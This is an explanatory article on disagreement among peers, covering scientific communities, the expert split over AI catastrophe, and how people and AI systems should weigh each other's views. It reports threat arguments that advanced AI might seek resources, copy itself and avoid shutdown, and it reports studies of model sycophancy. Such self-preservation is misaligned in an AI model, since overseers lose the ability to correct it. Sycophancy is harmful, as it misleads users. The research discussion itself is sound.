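In 2007, the philosopher Kevin Zollman used computer simulations to study how much scientists should share with each other. The scientists in his model, which he adapted from economics, are like doctors who know how often an old treatment works but not whether a new one is slightly better or slightly worse.

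1. Each doctor starts with a random credence that the new treatment is better.
2. Doctors with a credence above 0.5 give the new treatment to a batch of patients. The rest use the old one, which teaches them nothing new.
3. Each doctor sees her own results and those of the doctors she is in contact with, and updates her credence by Bayes' theorem.
4. They repeat this until nobody uses the new treatment or everyone is almost certain that it is better.

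Doctors may abandon a good treatment because, by chance, it does badly early on. Suppose a new treatment works 60 per cent of the time if it is better than the old one and 40 per cent if it is worse, and that the first round produces two more failures than successes. These results are 2.25 times as likely if the treatment is worse. Any doctor who sees them will now give it up if her initial credence that it was better was below about 0.69. If all the doctors see the same results, they may all give it up together, and then nobody will collect the evidence that could correct the mistake. If each doctor sees only a few others' results, it is more likely that some will keep testing it.

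Zollman found that doctors who each shared results with only two neighbours, as if sitting in a circle, settled on the better treatment more often, but more slowly, than doctors who shared theirs with everyone.

He illustrated the danger with the history of stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study by E. D. Palmer found no bacteria in stomach biopsies, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize. If fewer researchers had heard of Palmer's result, or more had doubted it, someone might have found the bacteria sooner.

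In 2010 Zollman showed that stubbornness can have the same benefit as limited communication. If the doctors share everything but some start with extreme credences, they will keep testing both treatments for longer. But if the doctors are stubborn and also share little, they may never settle on the better treatment. The community needs to disagree for long enough to collect good evidence, and then reach agreement.

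In a 2017 paper, Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested how general Zollman's first result was by varying the size of the community, the size of the batches and the difference between the treatments. They reported that sharing less helps only in a narrow range of cases, when the question is hard because there are few researchers, the batches are small and the treatments are almost equally good. In other cases communities nearly always find the better treatment, and they find it sooner when they share everything.

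The size of the difference between treatments matters because small differences are hard to distinguish from chance. If one treatment works 50 per cent of the time and the other 50.1 per cent, the better one will produce on average one extra success in a batch of 1,000 patients, while chance typically changes the total by about 16, so early results will often be misleading. If the better treatment works 60 per cent of the time, it will produce on average 100 extra successes, and one batch leaves little doubt about which is better.

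Zollman's model is not a good reason to recommend secrecy to scientists. It is also of little help in deciding how to respond to a peer's opinion, because the doctors in it share results, not opinions, and take full account of every result they see. Other models are closer to real stubbornness because their agents give less weight to evidence from people who disagree with them. Freeborn and his colleagues note that communities of such agents can fail to reach agreement and remain polarised for a long time.

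### Whether research needs steadfast believers

Bjørn Hallsson and Klemens Kappel argue that groups benefit when people defend what they believe. People are good at finding arguments for their own opinions and flaws in other people's. This looks like a fault in someone thinking alone, but in a discussion it divides the work, because each side looks for evidence the other would miss. If everyone moved to the middle as soon as they learned of a disagreement, they would have less motive to look for that evidence.

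In a 1998 experiment, David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a well-known logic puzzle about which of four cards you have to turn over to test a rule. Only 9 per cent of students working alone solved it, compared with 75 per cent of groups. The groups succeeded because members who had been wrong gave way to good arguments instead of holding firm. But they had an advantage that researchers often lack, since anyone can check the puzzle's answer once someone has explained it.

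Catherine Elgin reaches a similar conclusion about research without defending steadfast belief. She thinks we can choose what to accept but not what to believe, so it makes little sense to ask whether peers who disagree should keep their beliefs. Accepting a claim means being willing to use it as a premise in inquiry. On difficult questions, a discipline may gain if each side keeps accepting and developing its own position. Elgin's idea of acceptance is close to Fleisher's idea of endorsement, and a conciliationist can agree completely with her conclusion about research.

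A critic could reply that people don't work as hard for ideas they only half believe. There is some evidence for this. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that people produced more and better ideas when a member of their group really disagreed than when a member played devil's advocate. If this is true of research too, scientists who merely accept a minority view may be poor substitutes for those who believe it.

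But even if confidence makes someone a more useful dissenter, it doesn't make their view more likely to be true. If ten research teams are working on ten rival theories, each team might work best if it were 90 per cent confident in its own theory, but at least nine teams would still be wrong.

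## The split among experts over AI catastrophe

Experts disagree about how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to destroy humanity, and their estimates cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100 per cent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025) mentions two computer scientists at the extremes. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. Most experts are in between, but even the median estimates of different groups can differ by a factor of more than 100.

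### What surveys have found

Some of the newest estimates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists 339 experts. The panel also includes superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments.

In May and June 2026, panel members estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive die within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave this a 2 per cent chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 10 per cent if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can by then match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' written reasons show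 that they disagreed partly over whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before so many people died.

These are the experts' medians, so they don't show whether superforecasters still disagree with experts about catastrophe. The two groups are close on other questions. The median superforecaster saw a 70 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and the median expert saw a 62 per cent chance.

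They also agree about when very capable AI will arrive. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups gave an 80 per cent chance that before 2100 most panel members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. If it comes, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. So if the two groups still disagree about catastrophe, their timelines for such AI can't be the main reason.

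Another survey from 2026 sounds much more alarming. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The experts came from industry, academia, government and the community, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). But the 24 kinds include discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy, so "catastrophic" presumably doesn't always mean that a tenth of humanity dies.

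Severin Field surveyed AI experts to find the beliefs behind their disagreement. The survey went to 1,090 people, most of them authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Their answers fell into two clusters. People in one see AI as a tool that we can control and switch off, while people in the other expect advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation.

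About 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, so agreement with the first statement is a poor guide to how probable someone thinks a catastrophe is. The survey is good evidence that both outlooks exist, but not of how common they are, because nine in ten people didn't reply and the sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship to which Field also belonged.

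Older surveys found a similar spread. In 2023, thousands of AI researchers answered questions about extinction or a similar outcome. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports a median of 5 per cent on three versions of the question and 10 per cent on the fourth, and takes this as a sign that the result is robust. Tim van Erven, a researcher who took part and later regretted it, complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey didn't specify how extinction would happen. Asking the question in four ways doesn't answer this complaint if all four versions are equally vague.

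The clearest early evidence of a split came from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters tried to persuade one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

| Group | Event | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
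| AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar from AI | 5–10% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100, slow or rapid progress | 2% or 10% |

### Eight weeks of argument

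Some critics thought the people in the tournament hadn't argued for long enough, or hadn't heard the best case for worrying about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) tested this with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

The project ran in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament. The other eleven, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended or approved them.

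The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each of them had a video call with someone from the other group, where they had to summarise each other's views. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

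| | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001–2% | 2.4–55% |

The other side's arguments seem to explain little of even this small change. Six people in the concerned group lowered their estimates, but three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously, shortly after the release of GPT-4, then a very advanced model. Only one of the six cited a better understanding of the evidence, which was about how often other species died out after humans arrived.

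Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap either. At the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and its list mostly matched what the other group had written. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for everyone to die by 2100, that killing every human is hard, and that the case for worrying is mostly theoretical. The concerned group argued that nobody knows how to make an advanced AI pursue the goals its designers intend (the alignment problem). They also argued that competition makes companies careless, and that an AI with almost any goal would benefit from gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that people may understand an argument less deeply than a good summary suggests.

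Both groups distrusted long chains of assumptions, but they disagreed about which outcome needs one. Suppose five independent things must all go wrong for humanity to die out, and each has a 30 per cent chance of doing so. The risk is then 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 per cent. If instead five independent things must all go right for humanity to survive, and each has a 95 per cent chance of doing so, the risk is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. Each assumption sounds moderate, but the results are about as far apart as the two groups' estimates. Multiplying the probabilities can't establish which list of steps is right.

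### What would change their minds

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's estimates. The participants made forecasts on the most promising ones. The best crux for narrowing the disagreement between the groups was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant put the chance of this at 25 per cent, and the median sceptic put it at 1 per cent.

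Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with a typical pair they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.2 per cent and Yael at 22.9 per cent.

| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the tests find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Risk of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

The gap between Blake and Yael will widen to about 30 percentage points if the tests find the abilities and shrink to about 19 if they don't. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the pair's forecasts into a 22 per cent chance that the tests find them, and calculate that learning the result should close about 5 per cent of the gap on average, or roughly one percentage point.

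Even this small gain depends on giving Blake's forecast some weight. By Yael's own figures, the two possible estimates average 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4, or about 22.9 per cent, which is Yael's starting estimate. Nobody with consistent credences can expect new evidence to move them in a particular direction on average. The pair should expect to get closer only if the tests are less likely to find these abilities than Yael thinks.

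No near-term question did much better. One reason is that 2030 is early in the period up to 2100. Another is that someone with a credence of 0.1 per cent can't consistently think there is more than a 10 per cent chance that their credence will end up above 1 per cent.

Each group also trusted its own authorities. If at least three of five named alignment researchers said by 2030 that they had halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6 per cent, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent or more. If that happened, the median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1 per cent.

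These conditional estimates are unreliable. One question was about two AI incidents by 2030, each killing many people and the second killing more than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37 per cent if such incidents occurred. When the participants spent about an hour on a version of the question, the median was 17 per cent.

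### A thousand years

The groups disagreed much less when they considered a longer period and a broader set of bad outcomes caused by AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low average well-being.

| When the first such outcome happens | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

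The last row implies a 40 per cent chance of a bad outcome for the concerned group and 30 per cent for the sceptics. (The entries are separate medians, so the columns needn't add up to 100.) Both groups also thought AI would very probably surpass humans at over 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics thought some important tasks would still need people, robots would improve slowly, and society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

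Most of the sceptics didn't think that AI was harmless. They disagreed with the concerned group largely about how soon it could do severe damage and whether that damage would include extinction. However, the two groups' similar thousand-year figures are weak evidence that either group is right, because most research on forecasting accuracy covers questions that resolve within two years.

### How the forecasts have turned out

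Most of the collaboration's questions don't resolve until 2030, so it is too early to say which group made better short-term forecasts. The answers to 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions are known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

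| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But they all have much the same cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so they favour the experts far less. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. The experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in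 their own field, and in AI they happened to be closer to the truth.

Across all the resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and neither group beat a simple rule that predicted no change. People who made better short-term forecasts were no more or less worried about long-term risks. This record gives a modest reason to trust experts more than superforecasters about the speed of AI progress, but almost no reason to trust them more about whether AI will kill everyone.

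### Reasons for discounting the other side

People on each side often deny that their opponents are peers. Independence rules out discounting an opponent for a reason that rests on the disputed reasoning, so "she underestimates the risk" isn't enough. The reason also has to count more heavily against her side than against yours.

Sceptics can point out that people who work on AI safety chose that work because they were already worried. In the 2022 tournament, 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated AI as a major risk, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. You can accept this point whatever you think of the risk. It makes agreement among safety researchers weaker evidence, because you would have expected them to agree anyway. But it doesn't show that any one of them reasons badly, and people who think AI is safe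 may also be more willing to take jobs building it.

People concerned about AI catastrophe often say that sceptics don't know the arguments. Field found some support for this, since the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of all respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation.

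You can measure someone's familiarity with these ideas without taking sides, but the dispute is partly about whether this familiarity makes them a better judge. Someone who finds the basic idea implausible has little reason to learn the vocabulary. The safety researchers, for their part, knew somewhat less about ordinary machine learning. The charge of unfamiliarity fails against the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, who studied the arguments for weeks, summarised them well and still barely changed their views.

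Sceptics can cite the superforecasters' record as an independent reason to favour their own view. But superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within a year or two, and in the 2022 tournament they were no more accurate than experts. Several people in the concerned group also had strong forecasting records.

Financial interest is another independent reason to doubt an expert's judgment, just as a parent's love is a reason to doubt her praise of her child's violin playing. AI companies profit if the public thinks their products are safe, though they may also gain from describing their technology as immensely powerful. Safety researchers depend on funders who take the risk seriously. Still, financial interest doesn't explain much of the split. In Field's survey, academics were nearly as likely as people in industry to think that catastrophic risks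 are overstated, and superforecasters have no obvious stake in the answer.

The remaining possibility is a less visible bias. Blake thought the concerned group spent "too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity". Someone in that group could reply that sceptics find it hard to take any unprecedented disaster seriously.

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne has studied this way of dismissing opponents, which he calls debunking. To keep your belief by debunking an opponent, you need reason to think that she is more biased than you are. Psychologists have found that people readily see bias in others but miss it in themselves, partly because they look for their own bias by introspection, which seldom reveals it. Ballantyne argues that once you know this, you should often doubt your attempts at debunking. In the AI dispute, if both sides have good grounds for suspecting each other of bias,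 neither has gained a reason to be more confident, and an outsider has a reason to trust both less.

### Disagreeing about who is a peer

Peers can also disagree about whether they are peers. Mulligan, in *Disagreement, Peerhood, and Three Paradoxes of Conciliationism*, imagines that Jimmy, whom Tom considers a peer, tells Tom that he isn't Tom's intellectual equal and that Tom should ignore his opinions. Gausselin (2024), in *Conciliationism and the Peer-undermining Problem*, supposes in the same example that Tom's credence that Jimmy is his peer is 0.9 and Jimmy's is 0.1. Splitting the difference takes Tom to 0.5, so he no longer believes that Jimmy is his peer, although that belief was his reason for changing his credence.

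Gausselin argues that this makes conciliationism incoherent in the same way as the consumer magazine in Elga's example. Suppose Tom and Jimmy also disagree about a theory. Under conciliationism, Tom should give up his opinion of the theory because Jimmy is a peer, but he should also listen when Jimmy says that he needn't give it up. Exempting conciliationism from its own advice doesn't help, since neither of them doubts conciliationism.

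Knoks has replied that the puzzle isn't special to conciliationism, because it arises whenever someone says something that implies they are unreliable. That seems right. Tom can respond sensibly by considering everything Jimmy has said together. If he then thinks there is an even chance that Jimmy is a peer, he can move about half as far toward Jimmy's view as he would if he were sure.

Something similar happened in the adversarial collaboration, where one of the sceptics, Gus, said that long-term forecasts of this kind are very unreliable. If a concerned participant regards Gus as a peer on forecasting, she should become less sure that he can estimate the risk. But his doubt applies to her forecasts too, so it doesn't justify returning to her original figure.

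### What the main views recommend

On the equal weight view, how far each side should move towards the other depends on whether they should regard each other as peers. Elga's defence of Ann and Beth might excuse the two sides from doing so, because they disagree about much more than AI. The sceptics put more trust in base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before, while the concerned group puts more trust in theoretical arguments, so their dispute has some features of a deep disagreement. But unlike Ann and Beth, the two sides agreed about many related questions, including how capable AI will become this century, and they found a test whose result would matter to both. The 2022 tournament also provided independent evidence that they are similarly reliable, though only on short-term questions. It is therefore hard for either side to justify giving the other almost no weight.

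The justificationist view leads to a similar conclusion. You may hold firm if your belief was extremely well justified, as with 2+2=4, but nobody's estimate of this risk is nearly that secure. Participants on both sides stressed how uncertain their forecasts were, and one called theirs a back-of-the-envelope estimate.

The right-reasons and total-evidence views both favour whichever side judged the evidence correctly. Neither view helps the participants much, because each side thinks its own judgement was correct. Permissivism can allow for small differences in how people weigh theory against base rates, but it is implausible that the same evidence makes estimates of both 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent rational.

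### Pooling 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent

Suppose an outsider has no reason to trust either group more and wants a single figure. The result depends heavily on the pooling rule:

| Rule | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|
| Linear averaging | About 10% |
| Geometric pooling | About 1.7% |
| Multiplicative rule | About 0.03% |

The multiplicative rule gives a lower figure than either group did, because it treats each estimate as independent evidence and counts anything below 50 per cent as evidence against catastrophe. Neither assumption is reasonable here, because the groups had shared most of their arguments by the end, and nobody should start out thinking that extinction by 2100 is as likely as not.

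You can correct for the first problem by dividing by the odds everyone started from. If both groups began at 1 per cent, the pooled estimate is about 3 per cent, and if they began at 0.1 per cent, it is about 23 per cent. But a large part of their disagreement is about where to start, so the corrected estimate depends mostly on the starting odds you assume.

Geometric pooling suits people who share their information. Averaging makes sense if you think one of the two outlooks is basically right but can't tell which, since an even chance of each gives 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0.12, or about 10 per cent. With averaging, you can end up worried even if you don't think the concerned group is likely to be right. To get below 1 per cent, you would have to give their outlook less than about a 4.4 per cent chance of being right. A sceptic could object that any sufficiently alarming group could frighten you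 in this way. That objection works against groups you have independent reason to dismiss, but it is a poor one here because the usual reasons for dismissing the concerned group are weak or apply to the sceptics too.

The median of all 22 participants, about 2.2 per cent, doesn't measure what experts in general believe, because the researchers chose equal numbers from two groups that they knew disagreed. Adding two sceptics or two concerned participants could have changed the median noticeably.

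The experts disagree too widely for an outsider simply to defer to them. Their disagreement is a strong reason not to be nearly certain either way, and a reason to distrust any precise figure. Waiting won't help much, because reaching 2100 without an existential catastrophe is only about 1.25 times as likely on the sceptics' estimate as on the concerned group's (0.9988 / 0.80). Choosing between the two estimates therefore requires evidence about the steps that could lead to a catastrophe, such as whether advanced AI systems try to avoid being shut down and whether people manage to stop them.

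## When people and AI systems disagree with each other

A doctor may read a scan differently from an AI system, and a user may tell a chatbot that its answer is wrong. In both cases we can ask which side should revise its view, and by how much.

### Whether an AI system can be a peer

An AI system may never count as your peer on Gutting's definition, which requires peers to match in virtues such as thoughtfulness and honesty. On Elga's definition, it only needs to be as likely as you to be right when the two of you disagree. Many systems meet that condition on some questions and are more likely than you to be right on others.

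Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that expertise requires understanding, which AI systems lack. They conclude that a system's accuracy alone doesn't make it an expert to whom people ought to defer. But they think a person who uses a system well can form a hybrid agent with it, and that this hybrid can be an expert. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that generative systems write fluently but have no internal means of testing, withdrawing or defending a claim.

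According to Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Rico Hauswald counts as an epistemic authority anything that indicates the truth strongly enough that you should believe accordingly. Bell objects that this would make a tree's rings an authority on its age. Bell proposes treating AI systems as if they were human witnesses, unless they differ from people in some way that matters to the question. For example, you can choose between two AI systems much as you would between two experts, by looking at their track records, their biases and whether others agree with them.

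Tree rings are a good reason not to call every reliable indicator an authority. Counting them should still change your mind about a tree's age, even though the tree understands nothing. Reliability is what matters when you are deciding what to believe. Understanding matters indirectly, because someone who understands a subject can often tell when a case is unusual. A system without understanding may get an unusual case wrong and give no sign of it, so you have less reason to expect its good record to continue on new kinds of question.

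Understanding may also be valuable in itself. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) discusses the philosopher Ortmann's view that relying on AI requires only established reliability. It replies that this may be enough for knowledge, but that science also aims at human understanding. When you rely on a human expert, at least one person understands the matter, and others can question her and hold her to account. That is a good reason for people to study a theory that an AI system has produced, but it isn't a reason to doubt the theory.

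### Replacing your reasons or adding to them

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) accepts that some AI systems are authorities and asks how their users should respond. According to AI preemptionism, the system's output should replace your own reasons. The main argument is that if a system is right more often than you are, you will make more mistakes by mixing your judgment with its output than if you relied on the output alone.

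Lange thinks this is risky. Users may assume that a very accurate system has already taken into account everything they know. Human experts hesitate or contradict themselves when a question is beyond their expertise, but AI systems often show no such signs. And because many systems don't explain their outputs, a doctor who discards her own reasons may have no others to rely on.

He prefers a total-evidence view, on which the output is a weighty reason that you add to your own. You should normally defer to the system, but not if:

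- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated it
- there are signs that it is biased or keeps making the same mistakes
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees with it
- you have independent evidence that it plausibly didn't consider

Some arithmetic shows what is wrong with the argument for preemption. Suppose a system is right about 95 per cent of diagnoses and a doctor about 80 per cent, and their errors are independent. If they disagree about whether a patient has a disease, and the doctor knows only these figures, she should be about 83 per cent confident that the system is right. She should accept its diagnosis, as preemptionism recommends, but with less than the 95 per cent confidence she should have if she had no opinion of her own.

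If she is 99 per cent confident this time, and doctors this confident are right 99 per cent of the time, she should still be about 84 per cent confident that she is right and the system is wrong. The argument for preemption rests only on average reliability, so it leaves out what she knows about this case. It is much stronger when someone can't tell her good judgments from her bad ones.

### How reliability varies by subject

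How much to trust an AI system depends on the question, as it does with a person. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. A mathematician who had expected the opposite result doesn't need to estimate how reliable the AI system is, because Lean verifies every step. She only has to check that the formal statement correctly expresses the conjecture.

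AI systems are much less reliable about local voting rules. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on a test of seven AI products, run before the US midterm elections for a nonprofit that Gardner founded. In October, 13.9 per cent of their answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9 per cent could have led someone to miss a deadline or try to vote on the wrong day. The error rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

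The way the researchers reached a chatbot may have affected its score. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web. Either way, if a chatbot and a county election office give a voter different deadlines, the voter should believe the office.

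### Why several copies are not several witnesses

Asking a model the same question again, or asking several copies of it, doesn't help check its answer if it repeats its mistakes every time. Suppose a model always gets the same 90 per cent of questions right and always gives the same wrong answers to the rest. If ten copies agree, the chance that they are right is still 90 per cent. Ten independent witnesses who were each this reliable would almost certainly be right if they all agreed.

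Real models vary more than this from one run to the next, so repeated runs can remove random slips, but not mistakes that the model tends to make. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies the standard formula for correlated opinions to repeated attempts at competition mathematics. With an error correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a majority vote among three runs of a Gemini model scored 77.4 on questions about videos, while a single ordinary run scored 78.5. The runs often misread a video in the same way, and the vote then kept the mistake.

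*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) explains that if a model's most likely answer to a question is wrong, more runs make a wrong majority more likely, just as adding judges makes a majority less reliable when each judge is usually wrong. Althoubi's *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found, across 74,944 answers, that two wrong answers from the same model were more likely to match when the model had reasoned before answering.

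Different models also share many mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher correlations between models from the same developer and between models that are individually accurate, so shared mistakes may persist as models improve.

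In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but voting can't identify which one. A human colleague who hasn't consulted an AI system may therefore be a better second opinion than another model.

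A model's agreement is also weaker evidence if you have already told it what you think. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that even an ideal Bayesian will go wrong if she treats a chatbot's reply as independent evidence when the chatbot has selected it to fit her hypothesis. Suppose you are 60 per cent confident of an answer. If a model that is right 90 per cent of the time independently agrees with you, your confidence should rise to about 93 per cent. If the model would instead agree with you 95 per cent of the time when you are right and 50 per cent of the time when you are wrong, your confidence should rise only to about 74 per cent. You can avoid much of this by asking for the model's answer before you give your own.

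### When a model should yield to a user

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with a user even where its evidence points the other way. To measure it, we need to know how far the model should have moved. For a yes-or-no question with independent errors, if the model is right with probability m and the user with probability u, then after they disagree the model's confidence in its answer should be:

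new confidence = m(1 − u) / [m(1 − u) + (1 − m)u]

This is the same calculation as for two people who disagree. For a model that is 90 per cent reliable, it gives these results:

| User's reliability | Model's confidence after the user disagrees |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 60% | 86% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 95% | 32% |

The model should barely lower its confidence in its answer when a user who does little better than chance disagrees, but it should give up that answer when the user is someone who is right 95 per cent of the time. In practice, it usually has to estimate the user's reliability from the conversation, and someone who claims to be a pharmacist may not be one.

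A user who repeats the same objection more angrily adds almost no evidence. A bare "are you sure?" is weak evidence that an answer is wrong, because people probably challenge wrong answers more often than right ones. If they challenge wrong answers twice as often, a model that was 90 per cent confident should become about 82 per cent confident. If the user gives an argument or a source, the model should assess that too, because this calculation only accounts for the fact that the user objected.

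### Experiments that challenge models' answers

Early experiments, which began to appear in 2023, mostly measured how often models changed their answers. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. Sharma and colleagues found that assistants favoured agreeable answers over accurate ones, and traced this partly to the human ratings that developers used in training. Laban and colleagues found that models reversed their answers about 46 per cent of the time when asked "Are you sure?", which lowered their accuracy by 17 per cent on average.

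Alnasser and his colleagues put 2,310 scripted challenges, such as "That's completely false", to each of 14 models. The models kept their original claim in 65 per cent of the replies, softened it in 18 per cent and abandoned it in 15 per cent. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in only 0.8 per cent of cases, and a small DeepSeek model in 40 per cent. The models apologised in a third of their replies but kept the claim in 59 per cent of those, so an apology is a poor sign that a model has yielded. The figures don't show how often the models were right to hold firm, which depends on whether their original claims were correct.

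In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) compared models with the ideal calculation. Their main experiment used Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, and 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities.

1. The model chose between two latitudes, and the researchers worked out its confidence from the probabilities it gave to each answer.
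2. They told it what another model had answered and how accurate that model was, from 50 to 100 per cent. They had invented this adviser.
3. The model answered again, sometimes with its first answer in view and sometimes with that answer hidden. A person would remember the first answer, but the model had no access to it unless the researchers showed it.

The model changed its mind 13 per cent of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5 per cent of the time when that answer was hidden. Seeing the answer also made the model more confident, although it provided no new information. When the answer was hidden, the model's confidence moved about 2.6 times as far as it should have if the adviser disagreed, but only about 1.1 times as far if the adviser agreed.

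When its own first answer was hidden, the model usually switched to a disagreeing adviser's answer if its confidence was below a certain threshold. The next table shows that threshold and the one it should have used.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch below | Usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The model usually gave way to an adviser with 50 per cent accuracy, which is no better than a coin toss, unless its own confidence was at least 77 per cent. People in advice experiments typically make the opposite mistake and give other people's opinions too little weight.

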